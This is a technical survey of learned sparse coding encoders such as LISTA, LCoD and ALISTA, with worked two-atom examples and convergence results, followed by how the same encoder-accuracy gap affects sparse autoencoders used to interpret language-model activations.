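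The first objection is that tanh is steepest at zero. With a gain of 10, a weak filter response of 0.1 produces an output of 1, so a unit stays near zero only if its filter barely responds. Gregor and LeCun replaced tanh with the shrinkage function, which does produce exact zeros, and trained a separate threshold for each unit. They also tried learning the function itself, built from straight segments or a sum of bell curves. The learned function looked like shrinkage with slightly rounded corners and predicted the codes only slightly better, so they kept shrinkage.

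### Two overlapping atoms

The second objection applies no matter which function follows the filters. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (1, 0), and $\lambda=0.1$. The exact code is (0.9, 0), with an objective of 0.095. The second atom stays off because the first leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0), whose inner product with the second atom is 0.08, less than $\lambda$.

An encoder that compares the input with each atom separately gets responses of 1 and 0.8, and shrinking them gives the code (0.9, 0.7). The second atom is almost as active as the first, although the first already accounts for the input. The reconstruction is (1.46, 0.42), and the objective rises to 0.354.

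Freely trained filters could fix this case. The filters (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) each give 1 for their own atom and 0 for the other, so shrinking their responses to the input (1, 0) gives exactly (0.9, 0). Such filters exist because there are only as many atoms as dimensions. In an overcomplete dictionary, a filter generally can't cancel all the other atoms, so some of the competition has to happen between the units.

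### Learned ISTA

ISTA already contains this competition, in the matrix $S$ of its update $h(W_ex+Sz)$. Gregor and LeCun cut the algorithm off after a fixed number of steps $T$ and treated the result as a neural network:

$$z^{(0)}=h_\theta(W_ex),\qquad z^{(t)}=h_\theta\big(W_ex+Sz^{(t-1)}\big),\quad t=1,\dots,T.$$

They called this network LISTA, for learned ISTA. ISTA computes $W_e$, $S$ and the thresholds $\theta$ from the dictionary, but in LISTA all three are trainable. Every step uses the same $S$. With 100 pixels and 400 units, the network has 40,000 weights in $W_e$, 160,000 in $S$ and 400 thresholds. With $T=0$, the network reduces to the single-layer shrinkage encoder.

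Training starts from a finished dictionary. For each patch, a solver finds the exact code, and backpropagation through all the network's steps reduces the squared distance between the network's output and that code. Unlike in PSD, the solver's objective has no term that pulls the code toward the prediction, so the targets stay the same throughout training.

The two-atom example shows what there is to gain. ISTA with $L=2$ needs 21 steps to switch the second atom off. Now keep the atoms as filters, set both thresholds to 0.1, and choose

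$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1.53&-1.97\\-1.97&1.53\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's first code is (0.9, 0.7), and one step with this $S$ turns it into the exact code, (0.9, 0). For an input equal to the second atom, one step gives (0, 0.9), which is also exact. The result is nearly right for inputs the matrix was not designed for. For example, when the input is the sum of the two atoms, one step gives 0.96 for both coefficients, while the exact value is 0.94.

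But a second step with the same matrix turns (0.9, 0) into (2.28, −0.87), which is much worse than the starting point. ISTA, by contrast, would stay at the exact code once it got there. Gregor and LeCun warn that a trained encoder is not guaranteed to approach the exact code if it runs for more steps than it did in training.

LeCun's group was still using this architecture in 2021. The encoder in *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* is LISTA with ReLU in place of the shrinkage function. Without the extra steps, it would be $\max(0,Wx+b)$, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder.

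### Learned coordinate descent

A LISTA step updates all the coefficients at once, which takes up to $m^2$ multiplications. Gregor and LeCun's second network, learned coordinate descent (LCoD), updates one coefficient per step. It starts with $b=W_ex$ and $z=0$, and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the proposed code $\bar z=h_\theta(b)$.
2. Find the unit $k$ whose proposed value differs most from its current one.
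3. Add the change in that unit, multiplied by column $k$ of $S$, to $b$.
4. Set $z_k$ to its proposed value.

After the last step, the output is $h_\theta(b)$. Each step takes on the order of $m$ operations, because it uses only one column of $S$. Ordinary coordinate descent uses the same procedure with $W_e=D^\top$ and $S=I-D^\top D$. In the two-atom example, it needs one step, which sets the first coefficient to 0.9 and thereby lowers the second unit's value in $b$ from 0.8 to 0.08, below the threshold.

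LCoD's choice of the largest change can switch suddenly, but the output remains continuous and gradient training still works. With zero steps, LCoD is also the single-layer shrinkage encoder, so varying the number of steps directly shows how much competition adds.

### Prediction errors on photographs

Gregor and LeCun tested the encoders on 10 by 10 patches of the Berkeley photographs with $\lambda=0.5$. They learned one dictionary of 100 atoms and one of 400. The table gives the average squared distance to the exact code:

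| Encoder | 100 units | 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Single layer, shrinkage | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

Both objections are justified, but the first accounts for more of the error. With the overcomplete code of 400 units, replacing tanh with shrinkage removes 5.9 of the 10.7, and the first step of competition removes another 2.4. The remaining six steps remove only 0.8, a third of what is left. With 100 units, those six steps remove almost two thirds of the remaining error.

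The paper doesn't give the average squared length of the exact codes, which is needed to convert these distances into percentages. But the first step of FISTA can't move a code farther from the exact one, so the squared length must be at least about 21 and 22. The tanh encoder's error is then at most 49% with 400 units, similar to the 49% found in the 2008 PSD experiments with a smaller dictionary. Seven-step LISTA's error is at most 7%. Like the 2008 report, the paper doesn't compare the codes' energies, so it leaves the amortization gap unknown.

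FISTA needs 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with 100 units, and 35 steps with 400 units. Gregor and LeCun conclude from this that LISTA is roughly 20 times faster. The advantage in multiplications is somewhat smaller, because with 400 units a LISTA step takes about 160,000 and a FISTA step about 80,000. If neither program skips zeros, LISTA is about 14 times faster with 400 units and about 10 times faster with 100. LISTA can save more multiplications by dropping weak connections. Forcing about 80% of the entries of $S$ to stay at zero raised the one-step error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

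LCoD has a similar advantage over its own solver, with five steps as accurate as 100 steps of ordinary coordinate descent. With many steps, however, ordinary coordinate descent is more accurate than LCoD trained from random weights. Starting LCoD from the solver's own matrices helps when there are many steps but seems to make networks with few steps less accurate.

### Recognizing digits with exact and predicted codes

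A second set of experiments tested whether better predictions improve recognition on MNIST. In one, each digit had a single code of 784 units. In the other, it had 25 codes of 256 units, computed from overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A logistic regression classifier used the codes directly, with no pooling. These are its error rates with coordinate descent stopped early and with LCoD:

| Steps | Whole digits, untrained | Whole digits, LCoD | Patches, untrained | Patches, LCoD |
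|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.74% | 2.65% | 2.24% | 1.66% |
| 1 | 5.53% | 2.55% | 2.30% | 1.60% |
| 5 | 6.71% | 2.33% | 1.82% | 1.47% |
| 10 | 5.24% | 2.32% | 1.58% | 1.42% |
| 50 | 2.57% | 2.29% | 1.46% | 1.39% |
| To convergence | 2.15% | – | 1.33% | – |

Exact codes gave the lowest error in both experiments. The single-layer encoder misclassified 50 more of the 10,000 test digits than exact codes did (0.50 percentage points) with whole-digit codes, and 33 more (0.33 points) with patches. Both differences are well above the 0.1 points that Gregor and LeCun treat as insignificant. Ten steps of LCoD closed about two thirds of the gap on whole digits and almost three quarters on patches. Gregor and LeCun describe the ten-step results as very close to optimal. By their 0.1-point threshold, this is true for patches, where the remaining gap is 0.09 points, but not for whole digits, where it is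 0.17.

These results count against the 2008 claim that predicted codes classify better than exact ones. The test is more sensitive because the encoders differ in accuracy while the dictionary and the type of classifier stay the same. Classification error mostly falls as the predicted codes approach the exact ones. The advantage reported in 2008 was within or close to the margin of error, and random filters later did just as well in a similar system.

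The two findings could both be true. The 2008 system averaged neighboring positions and had only 30 labeled images per class, whereas the MNIST classifier received every coefficient and had far more labels. Seung found that a linear classifier can learn to ignore the instability of exact codes if it has enough examples. Predicted codes might therefore have an advantage when labels are scarce, although Coates and Ng found that a search helped most in that case. In the group's 2011 recognition tests, more accurate encoders brought little benefit after fine-tuning.

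In the MNIST experiments, running coordinate descent to convergence on whole digits took only 4.6 times as long as running the single-layer encoder, because each step adds only about 1% to the computation needed to multiply the image by the filters. For patches, it took 37 times as long, while ten steps of LCoD took 2.1 times as long. When a system needs exact codes, Gregor and LeCun suggest starting the solver from LCoD's prediction, which should save some steps.

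### Why training beats the solver on familiar inputs

Gregor and LeCun argue that a short network can outperform ISTA, a carefully designed algorithm with the same structure, because the network solves an easier problem. ISTA has to work for every possible input, while the network only has to work for inputs like those in its training set.

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, identify one source of the solver's inefficiency. ISTA's step size, $1/L$, is small enough to be safe even if every atom is active. If only the atoms in a set $A$ are active before and after the step, a larger step of $1/L_A$ is also safe, where $L_A$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ for those atoms alone. For a large dictionary of random atoms with $k$ of them active,

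$$\frac{L_A}{L}\approx\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{k/n}}{1+\sqrt{m/n}}\right)^2 .$$

With 100 pixels, 400 atoms and 20 active atoms, this ratio is 0.23, so the steps can be more than four times as long. A solver could calculate $L_A$ at every step, but that would take too much computation for large dictionaries. Training can find step sizes that suit the typical number of active atoms without adding computation during inference.

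The same example shows why the advantage disappears on unfamiliar inputs. An input that needs 200 atoms has a larger $L_A$, so the learned step may overshoot. Unlike a trained network, Ablin and colleagues' solver with computed step sizes checks whether a new atom has become active and, if so, returns to the safe step.

Even within the training distribution, parameters trained to work well on average are often suboptimal for individual inputs, as Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) point out in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*. They add a second network that chooses the step sizes and thresholds for each input while the encoder runs.

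A change in the dictionary causes similar problems. In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested learned encoders on inputs from slightly altered dictionaries. Two did worse than FISTA, even though their training data included such alterations. A third, which computes new weights for each altered dictionary, did better than FISTA as long as the alterations were about as small as those in training.

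### One step as approximate sparse coding

Denil proved that thresholding the atom responses amounts to one ISTA step of size 1, which provides a theory for encoders with no training. The proof shows which problem such an encoder starts to solve, but doesn't bound how close it gets to the solution. In an overcomplete dictionary of unit atoms, $L$ is at least $m/n$, so a step size of 1 is larger than the $1/L$ that ISTA allows. Overshooting probably explains why the untrained single-step codes for whole MNIST digits had a squared distance of 2,143 from the exact codes. A step size of $1/L$ would divide every coefficient by $L$, which makes little difference to a linear classifier.

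Denil also derived single-step encoders from other solvers. One of them, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), produces

$$h_{\lambda/\rho}\big((D^\top D+\rho I)^{-1}D^\top x\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant. The inverse matrix corrects the filters for the overlap between atoms. In the two-atom example, as $\rho$ approaches zero, the filters become (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), the ones that repaired the code.

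This correction can't replace competition between atoms in an overcomplete dictionary. The corrected filters can also be written as $D^\top(DD^\top+\rho I)^{-1}$. If the atoms are spread evenly over all directions, $DD^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the correction only rescales the original filters. In Denil's tests, ADMM's best accuracy was 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on STL-10. FISTA, whose first step uses the atoms themselves as filters, reached 77.5% and 62.8%.

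Denil also criticizes the 2010 experiments. Their untrained comparison on MNIST used only coordinate descent, and Denil found that ISTA-type solvers give much better features when stopped early. A method that changes one coefficient at a time reached only 66.7% on CIFAR-10. Part of LCoD's large advantage over the untrained solver may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### When the layers converge to the true code

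Later theoretical work studies whether adding layers to a learned encoder would eventually give the right answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, assume that each input is $x=Dz^{\text{true}}+\varepsilon$, where $D$ is known, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and the true code has at most $s$ nonzero coefficients, none larger than $B$. The goal is to recover the true code, which differs from the exact code because the L1 penalty makes the exact code's coefficients too small even without noise.

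They allow each layer its own $W_e$, $S$ and threshold. Their first theorem says that if the network converges to the true code for all such inputs without noise, and the matrices $S$ stay bounded, then

$$S-(I-W_eD)\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\to0$$

as the layers get deeper. The reason is that a layer which receives the true code has to return it unchanged. A threshold would make every active coefficient smaller, so the thresholds have to vanish. The rest of the layer computes $(W_eD+S)z^{\text{true}}$, which equals $z^{\text{true}}$ for all sparse codes only if $S=I-W_eD$. ISTA's matrices satisfy this relation, but the hand-chosen $S$ in the two-atom example does not.

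Building the relation into every layer gives the simpler update

$$z^{(k+1)}=h_{\theta_k}\Big(z^{(k)}+W_k^\top\big(x-Dz^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that, if $s$ is small enough, there are weights and thresholds for which

$$\|z^{(k)}-z^{\text{true}}\|_2\le sB\,e^{-ck}+C\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ limits the size of the noise and $c$ and $C$ are positive constants. Without noise, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor with every layer. ISTA's guaranteed rate is much slower, with its objective approaching the minimum only in proportion to $1/k$ until the set of active atoms settles.

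The proof depends on weights that overlap as little as possible with the wrong atoms. Require $w_i^\top d_i=1$ for every unit, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the smallest achievable value of the largest overlap $|w_i^\top d_j|$ between different units. Suppose there is no noise, only correct atoms are active, and their total absolute error is at most $e$. The interference that reaches any unit from the other atoms is then at most $\tilde\mu e$, so a threshold of $\tilde\mu e$ keeps all the wrong atoms off. Each of the $s$ correct coefficients can be off by the interference plus the threshold. Adding these errors gives a new total of at most $(2s-1)\tilde\mu e$, which is smaller than $e$ if

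$$s<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1{\tilde\mu}\Big).$$

This condition is strict. The matrix $W^\top D$ has ones on its diagonal but a rank of at most $n$, so $\tilde\mu\ge\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. Chen and colleagues used 500 random atoms in 250 dimensions in their simulations, where $\tilde\mu$ is at least 0.045. The condition then allows at most 11 active atoms, but their test codes had about 50. The condition allows at most six for the 400 atoms and 100 pixels of the 2010 experiments.

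The trained networks nevertheless matched the theory. In a 16-layer LISTA with unrestricted weights, $S$ approached $I-W_eD$ and the thresholds approached zero in the deeper layers. The simpler network was as accurate at its output and more accurate in its inner layers. The theorem shows only that good parameters exist, so the evidence that training can find them comes from these simulations.

Photographs have no known true codes, so Chen and colleagues instead used a reconstruction error and an L1 penalty to train the networks for their experiment on reconstructing image patches from a limited number of measurements. They also let the largest coefficients in each layer skip the threshold. This version beat plain LISTA by 0.08 to 0.40 decibels, a small gain compared with the differences in the simulations.

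### Weights computed from the dictionary

ALISTA, for analytic LISTA, removes the weight matrices from training altogether. Liu and colleagues compute one matrix from the dictionary and use it in every layer, by minimizing the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top D$ subject to $w_i^\top d_i=1$. The solution is

$$w_i=\frac{(DD^\top)^{-1}d_i}{d_i^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}d_i}.$$

Apart from scaling, these are the overlap-corrected filters of the single ADMM step with $\rho$ near zero. Training then sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer. With 16 layers, 250 dimensions and 500 atoms, that leaves 32 numbers to train instead of two million weights. Training took 6 minutes instead of about an hour and a half, and the network was about as accurate as the fully trained versions, with or without noise.

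Liu and colleagues prove linear convergence, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, under the same condition on $s$ and for inputs without noise. They also prove that if the active atoms are random and the network never activates a wrong one, then with high probability its error can't shrink faster than by some constant factor per layer. More training could improve the factor, but convergence would still be linear.

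A difference in data may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2010 conclusion that a small amount of competition specific to the data is what makes the encoders accurate. Liu and colleagues placed the nonzero coefficients independently at random, so their data had no patterns of co-occurrence among atoms. Patches of photographs do have such patterns, and a trained $S$ could use them.

### Convergence to the exact code

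Ablin and colleagues instead analyze the problem that PSD and LISTA originally addressed, predicting the code that minimizes the sparse coding objective for a fixed $\lambda$. They show that if the layers of a network with Chen's structure converge to the exact code for all inputs of a fixed scale, the deepest layers must become ordinary ISTA steps with learned step sizes.

The argument starts from an input $x=d_j+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and perpendicular to the unit atom $d_j$. The exact code uses only this atom, with a coefficient of $1-\lambda$, and leaves a remainder of $\lambda d_j+\varepsilon$. The layer leaves this code unchanged only if the response of the filter $w_j$ to the remainder exactly cancels the threshold. This must hold for every small $\varepsilon$, so $w_j$ can have no component perpendicular to $d_j$ and must be a multiple of it.

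ALISTA's filters generally differ from the atoms, and Ablin and colleagues report that ALISTA fails in this setting. Their network, Step-LISTA, keeps the atoms as filters and learns one step size per layer. It was competitive with other learned networks when the codes were sparse enough.

They also train the network differently, by minimizing the average sparse coding objective of its outputs. This is the same as minimizing the average amortization gap, because the exact codes' average objective doesn't depend on the network. With enough layers, the best network under this loss brings the gap to zero, because it can do no worse than ISTA.

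These theorems apply to the deepest layers and have little bearing on the first few steps, which brought the largest gains in 2010. A network with one or two steps doesn't have to leave the exact code unchanged in later layers, so it can use matrices like the one in the two-atom example, which reaches the answer in one step but would move away from it in the next.

Later work has mostly reduced the number of learned parameters further or changed the kind of guarantee. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) replaces most of the training with tuning a few settings, and *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes the resulting network as ALISTA with an added momentum term. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) uses sample problems to obtain statistical guarantees for LISTA, ALISTA and two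 related networks. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) repeats ALISTA's fast convergence result but ties it to supervised training. It notes that sparse coding has, in principle, no true code to use as a target, so LISTA learns from a solver's output.

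## The same gap in sparse autoencoders trained on language models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what a language model's activations represent. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token (a word or piece of a word), and its individual entries are often hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the features present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image model, whose representation of an elephant with a pink ball is close to the sum of its representations of the elephant alone and the ball alone.

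If only a few features are present at a time, finding them is a sparse coding problem. Ideally, the SAE's atoms are the feature directions, and the code lists which features are present and how strongly. Inaccurate codes matter more here than in object recognition, because someone interpreting a language model takes each active unit as evidence that a particular feature is present.

The encoder is again one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, often ReLU. Some sparse autoencoders instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest responses, or JumpReLU, which keeps those above a learned threshold; both set the rest to zero. Standard training with an L1 penalty corresponds to PSD with an infinite $\alpha$.

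### Why one pass cannot recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder can't always find the right code, even when a search could. Suppose a layer of $M$ dimensions has $N$ features, with $M<N$. The input is $x=Ds$, where the true code $s$ has at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, with $K\ge 2$. They assume that $D$ has the restricted isometry property, meaning it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so different sparse codes can't produce the same input. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then guarantees that a search can recover $s$ if $M$ is large enough, roughly $K\log(N/K)$.

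The proof is short if all coefficients are positive. Before the nonlinearity, an encoder with filters $W$ computes

$$Wx=WDs=As,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the response of unit $i$ to atom $j$. When only atom $i$ is active, unit $i$ has to output its coefficient, so $A_{ii}=1$. Now switch on atom $j$ as well. The correct output of unit $i$ is still $s_i$, but its response changes by $A_{ij}s_j$, so $A_{ij}$ has to be zero. The same holds for every pair of atoms, so $A$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But $A$ is the product of an $N\times M$ matrix and an $M\times N$ matrix, so its rank is at most $M$. This is a contradiction, because $M<N$.

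The published proof covers only ReLU encoders without biases. Adding biases doesn't help if the coefficients can take any positive value, because unit $i$ must output exactly $s_i$ for every value, which forces its bias to be zero. The argument above uses only the values of active units, so it also applies to TopK and JumpReLU.

The theorem is about recovering the true code, which differs from closing the amortization gap because the exact code may not be the true one.

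### Five atoms in a plane

A ReLU encoder can fail even when only one atom is active at a time, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In one example, five unit atoms lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and the active one can have any positive coefficient. The code is easy to find because the input's direction identifies the atom and the input's length is the coefficient.

Consider the ReLU unit for the atom $d_1=(1,0)$, with filter $w$ and bias $b$. To report the coefficient $a$ exactly, it needs

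$$a\,w^\top d_1+b=a\quad\text{for every }a>0,$$

so $b=0$ and $w^\top d_1=1$. The filter therefore has the form $(1,t)$. The two neighboring atoms are $(0.31,\,0.95)$ and $(0.31,\,-0.95)$, and the filter's responses to them are $0.31+0.95t$ and $0.31-0.95t$. These add up to 0.62 whatever $t$ is, so at least one is positive. With no bias to suppress it, the unit responds to that neighbor at every size.

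If the filters equal the atoms, the input $d_1$ produces the code (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). Three units are active instead of one, and the reconstruction is 19% too long.

A negative bias can keep the neighboring units at zero, but it also distorts the size of the correct unit's output. Suppose the coefficients range from 1 to 2 and the filters still equal the atoms. A threshold of 0.62 is just enough to keep the wrong units off. The correct unit then outputs 0.38 for a coefficient of 1 and 1.38 for a coefficient of 2, so the second output is 3.6 times the first when it should be twice as large.

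JumpReLU avoids this problem if the largest coefficient is less than about 3.2 times the smallest, because it doesn't subtract the threshold from the responses it keeps. TopK with $k=1$ gives the exact code for coefficients of every size. But when two overlapping atoms are active together, each changes the other's response, and neither nonlinearity corrects for this.

### Every code or most codes

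The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs by Rangamani and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues that a similar one-layer encoder can recover sparse codes with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these earlier guarantees are weaker because they assume that the codes are random and that the weights start close to the true dictionary, and they allow approximate answers or a small chance of failure. The new theorem concerns exact recovery of every $K$-sparse code, so a single code that the encoder fails to recover is enough to prove it. It does not apply to encoders with several steps, such as LISTA, because the rank argument covers only one pass.

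The theorem therefore sets no minimum size for the error on real activations. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular and few are active, the interference may be too small to matter. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of when it becomes serious. For a million features with 100 active, the paper estimates that a search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the code, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but not for the linear method.

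Those estimates leave out constant factors, and an SAE encoder is somewhat more powerful than a linear readout because it is nonlinear. Still, the estimates make it plausible that language models represent features that SAE encoders can't isolate. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) also suggests this.

### Recovering known codes

O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They scored each code with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs every unit with a true feature and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. A score of 1 means the code recovers the true features perfectly, except for the order and scale of its units.

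In the first test, the encoders learned to predict the true codes directly, so the dictionary played no part. The test compared an SAE encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have a hidden layer between the input and the code. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. MLPs of every width overtook the SAE after about the same total computation. The SAE encoder fell short even when trained on the true codes, so its architecture was at least part of the problem.

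In the second test, the dictionary was known but the codes weren't, and the encoders learned by reconstructing the input. The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. A search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest.

The third test was closest to real use, because the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, from 1,024 training examples. Ordinary sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's. The MLP learned a similarly good dictionary, but its codes were only slightly better than the SAE's. When some features were much more common and stronger than others, as is probably true of language models, sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

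The absolute scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the nonzero coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, so half of them were negative, but ReLU can't output negative values. Even a unit that matched every positive coefficient exactly and output zero for the negative ones would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true coefficients. This doesn't affect comparisons between encoders that both end in ReLU.

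### More powerful encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three systems on 406 million tokens of web text, using activations from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each system learned 16,896 atoms for a 768-dimensional space. For the search, they used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which took 100 gradient steps for each batch of activations.

To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens on which a unit was most active and asked for an explanation of what the unit detects. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict whether the unit would be active on new examples. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that the predictions caught. They tested 500 random units from each system:

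| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Active atoms | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA search | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations better than the SAE with fewer active atoms, and its units were much easier to explain. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that an encoder must be simple for its features to be interpretable. They don't know why the MLP's advantage was so large. The explanations relied on each unit's strongest activations, and a unit that is easy to explain from those could be much less clear when it is weakly active.

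The result is better evidence for deeper encoders than for searching. An MLP produces its code in one pass, and the search's features were no more interpretable than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the search's low score to poor tuning. Because each system learned its own dictionary, the test can't separate the effect of better codes from that of better atoms.

By their formulas for counting operations, for this dictionary the MLP takes about six times as much computation per token as the SAE, and a gradient search of 100 steps takes about 100 times as much.

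### Searching with a trained decoder

An experiment that takes less compute is inference-time optimization, which keeps a trained SAE's decoder but replaces its encoder with a search for a code. Lewis Smith tried this in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), mainly to judge a dictionary's quality independently of its encoder.

The search was a variant of matching pursuit, which starts with the whole input as the remainder. At each step it picks the atom that best matches the remainder, uses the size of the match as the coefficient, and subtracts that atom's contribution. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) again and a true code of (1, 0.5), the input is (1.4, 0.3). An encoder whose filters equal the atoms gives the responses 1.4 and 1.3, which count most of the input twice. Matching pursuit picks the first atom with a coefficient of 1.4, which leaves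 a remainder of (0, 0.3), and then picks the second atom with a coefficient of 0.18.

The coefficients in the resulting code, (1.4, 0.18), are still the wrong size because matching pursuit doesn't correct the first one after adding the second atom. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the chosen coefficients at each step and finds (1, 0.5) exactly. Smith used gradient pursuit, which replaces the recalculation with a single gradient step and is easier to run on the processors used for neural networks.

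The main results came from a one-layer language model. Google DeepMind replaced the model's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text it retained. With the same number of active atoms, codes found by search preserved considerably more of that ability than the SAE's own codes. Search did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it couldn't make up for a lack of useful atoms.

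The best dictionary came from an SAE with an average of 99 active atoms, and it remained the best when the search could use far fewer. With about 20 active atoms, it did better than the dictionary of an SAE trained for that level of sparsity. So a dense SAE can learn better atoms than a sparse one, even for sparse codes. Keeping only the strongest of the original encoder's outputs pointed to the same conclusion.

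The search and the encoder mostly agreed on strong features but often chose different features, especially among the weaker ones. In one example, their values for an interpretable feature were highly correlated when the feature was strong but barely correlated when it was weak. Smith inspected a few features and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but this check was too small for Google DeepMind to recommend replacing encoders with a search.

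Part of gradient pursuit's advantage at equal sparsity may also come from how active atoms are counted. SAE encoders often produce many tiny activations that count as active atoms but do little for the reconstruction, while gradient pursuit rarely produces them.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a small gain from searching. With its most economical dictionary, the encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit chose about 82% of the same atoms. The search reduced the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to better coefficients for the chosen atoms, but it was 2.6 times slower than the encoder. With a standard dense dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster, because the search had to choose its atoms one after another.

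### Encoders built as short searches

Inference-time optimization can't improve the atoms an SAE has learned. An alternative is to build the search into the encoder and train the dictionary with it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps and backpropagates through them to train the dictionary. Each choice of atom depends only on the part of the input not yet reconstructed, so the encoder tends to choose atoms that complement one another. TopK, by contrast, can select several near-duplicates.

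MP-SAE has the same weaknesses as matching pursuit. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that it never revises a coefficient or removes a wrongly chosen atom, so an early mistake affects every later step. It also doesn't minimize a fixed objective, which makes it harder to say what its codes mean. FISTA can correct both wrong coefficients and wrongly chosen atoms, because it updates all the coefficients together and can set any of them back to zero.

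*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proposes an encoder that can change which atoms it has selected. It adds learned correction steps to a TopK SAE, somewhat like those in LISTA, but ties them to the decoder's dictionary so that they move the code toward a better reconstruction. After each step, it keeps at most $k$ atoms. More steps can therefore improve the code without adding active atoms, whereas MP-SAE adds an atom at every step.

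*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA, 2025) uses matching pursuit instead of a trained encoder. It builds its dictionary from the language model's own activations and expresses new activations in terms of them.

### Wrong codes and wrong dictionaries

A bad code can come from an encoder that misses the right atoms or from a dictionary that doesn't contain them. In the example with five atoms in the plane, the dictionary is correct and the code (0.84, 0.26, 0, 0, 0.26) reconstructs $d_1$ almost perfectly, but it uses three atoms where the true code uses one. A search with an L1 penalty would find the right atom, so the error comes from the encoder. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that even perfect reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct code.

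If every atom in the learned dictionary is rotated by 36 degrees, each true direction lies halfway between two learned ones. Apart from a little shrinkage, the exact code for $d_1$ gives the two nearest atoms coefficients of 0.62 each. The reconstruction is again nearly perfect, and the amortization gap is zero if the encoder finds this code. But the code is wrong because it splits one true direction across two atoms, and no search with this dictionary can correct it.

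On synthetic data, researchers can separate encoder error from dictionary error by running the same search with the learned dictionary and with the true one. Any improvement from replacing the SAE's encoder with the search measures encoder error, and any further improvement from using the true dictionary measures dictionary error. For a language model the true dictionary is unknown, so researchers can only compare the encoder with the search, and only on the objective or on performance at some task.

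The two errors can also have a common cause. During SAE training, the dictionary learns from the encoder's codes, so a poor encoder can lead to poor atoms, and replacing the encoder afterward doesn't fix them.

### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this method to find out why SAEs do badly when the test data differ from the training data. They kept the features the same but changed which ones occurred together. Whenever the first feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier then had to predict from the code whether the first feature's value was above 0.5.

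FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations with 50 to 10,000 features, so the task is solvable with a search and a good dictionary. Ordinary sparse coding, which learns its own dictionary with FISTA, reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

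More training data didn't help the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, sparse coding's correlation with the true codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples grew from 100 to 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

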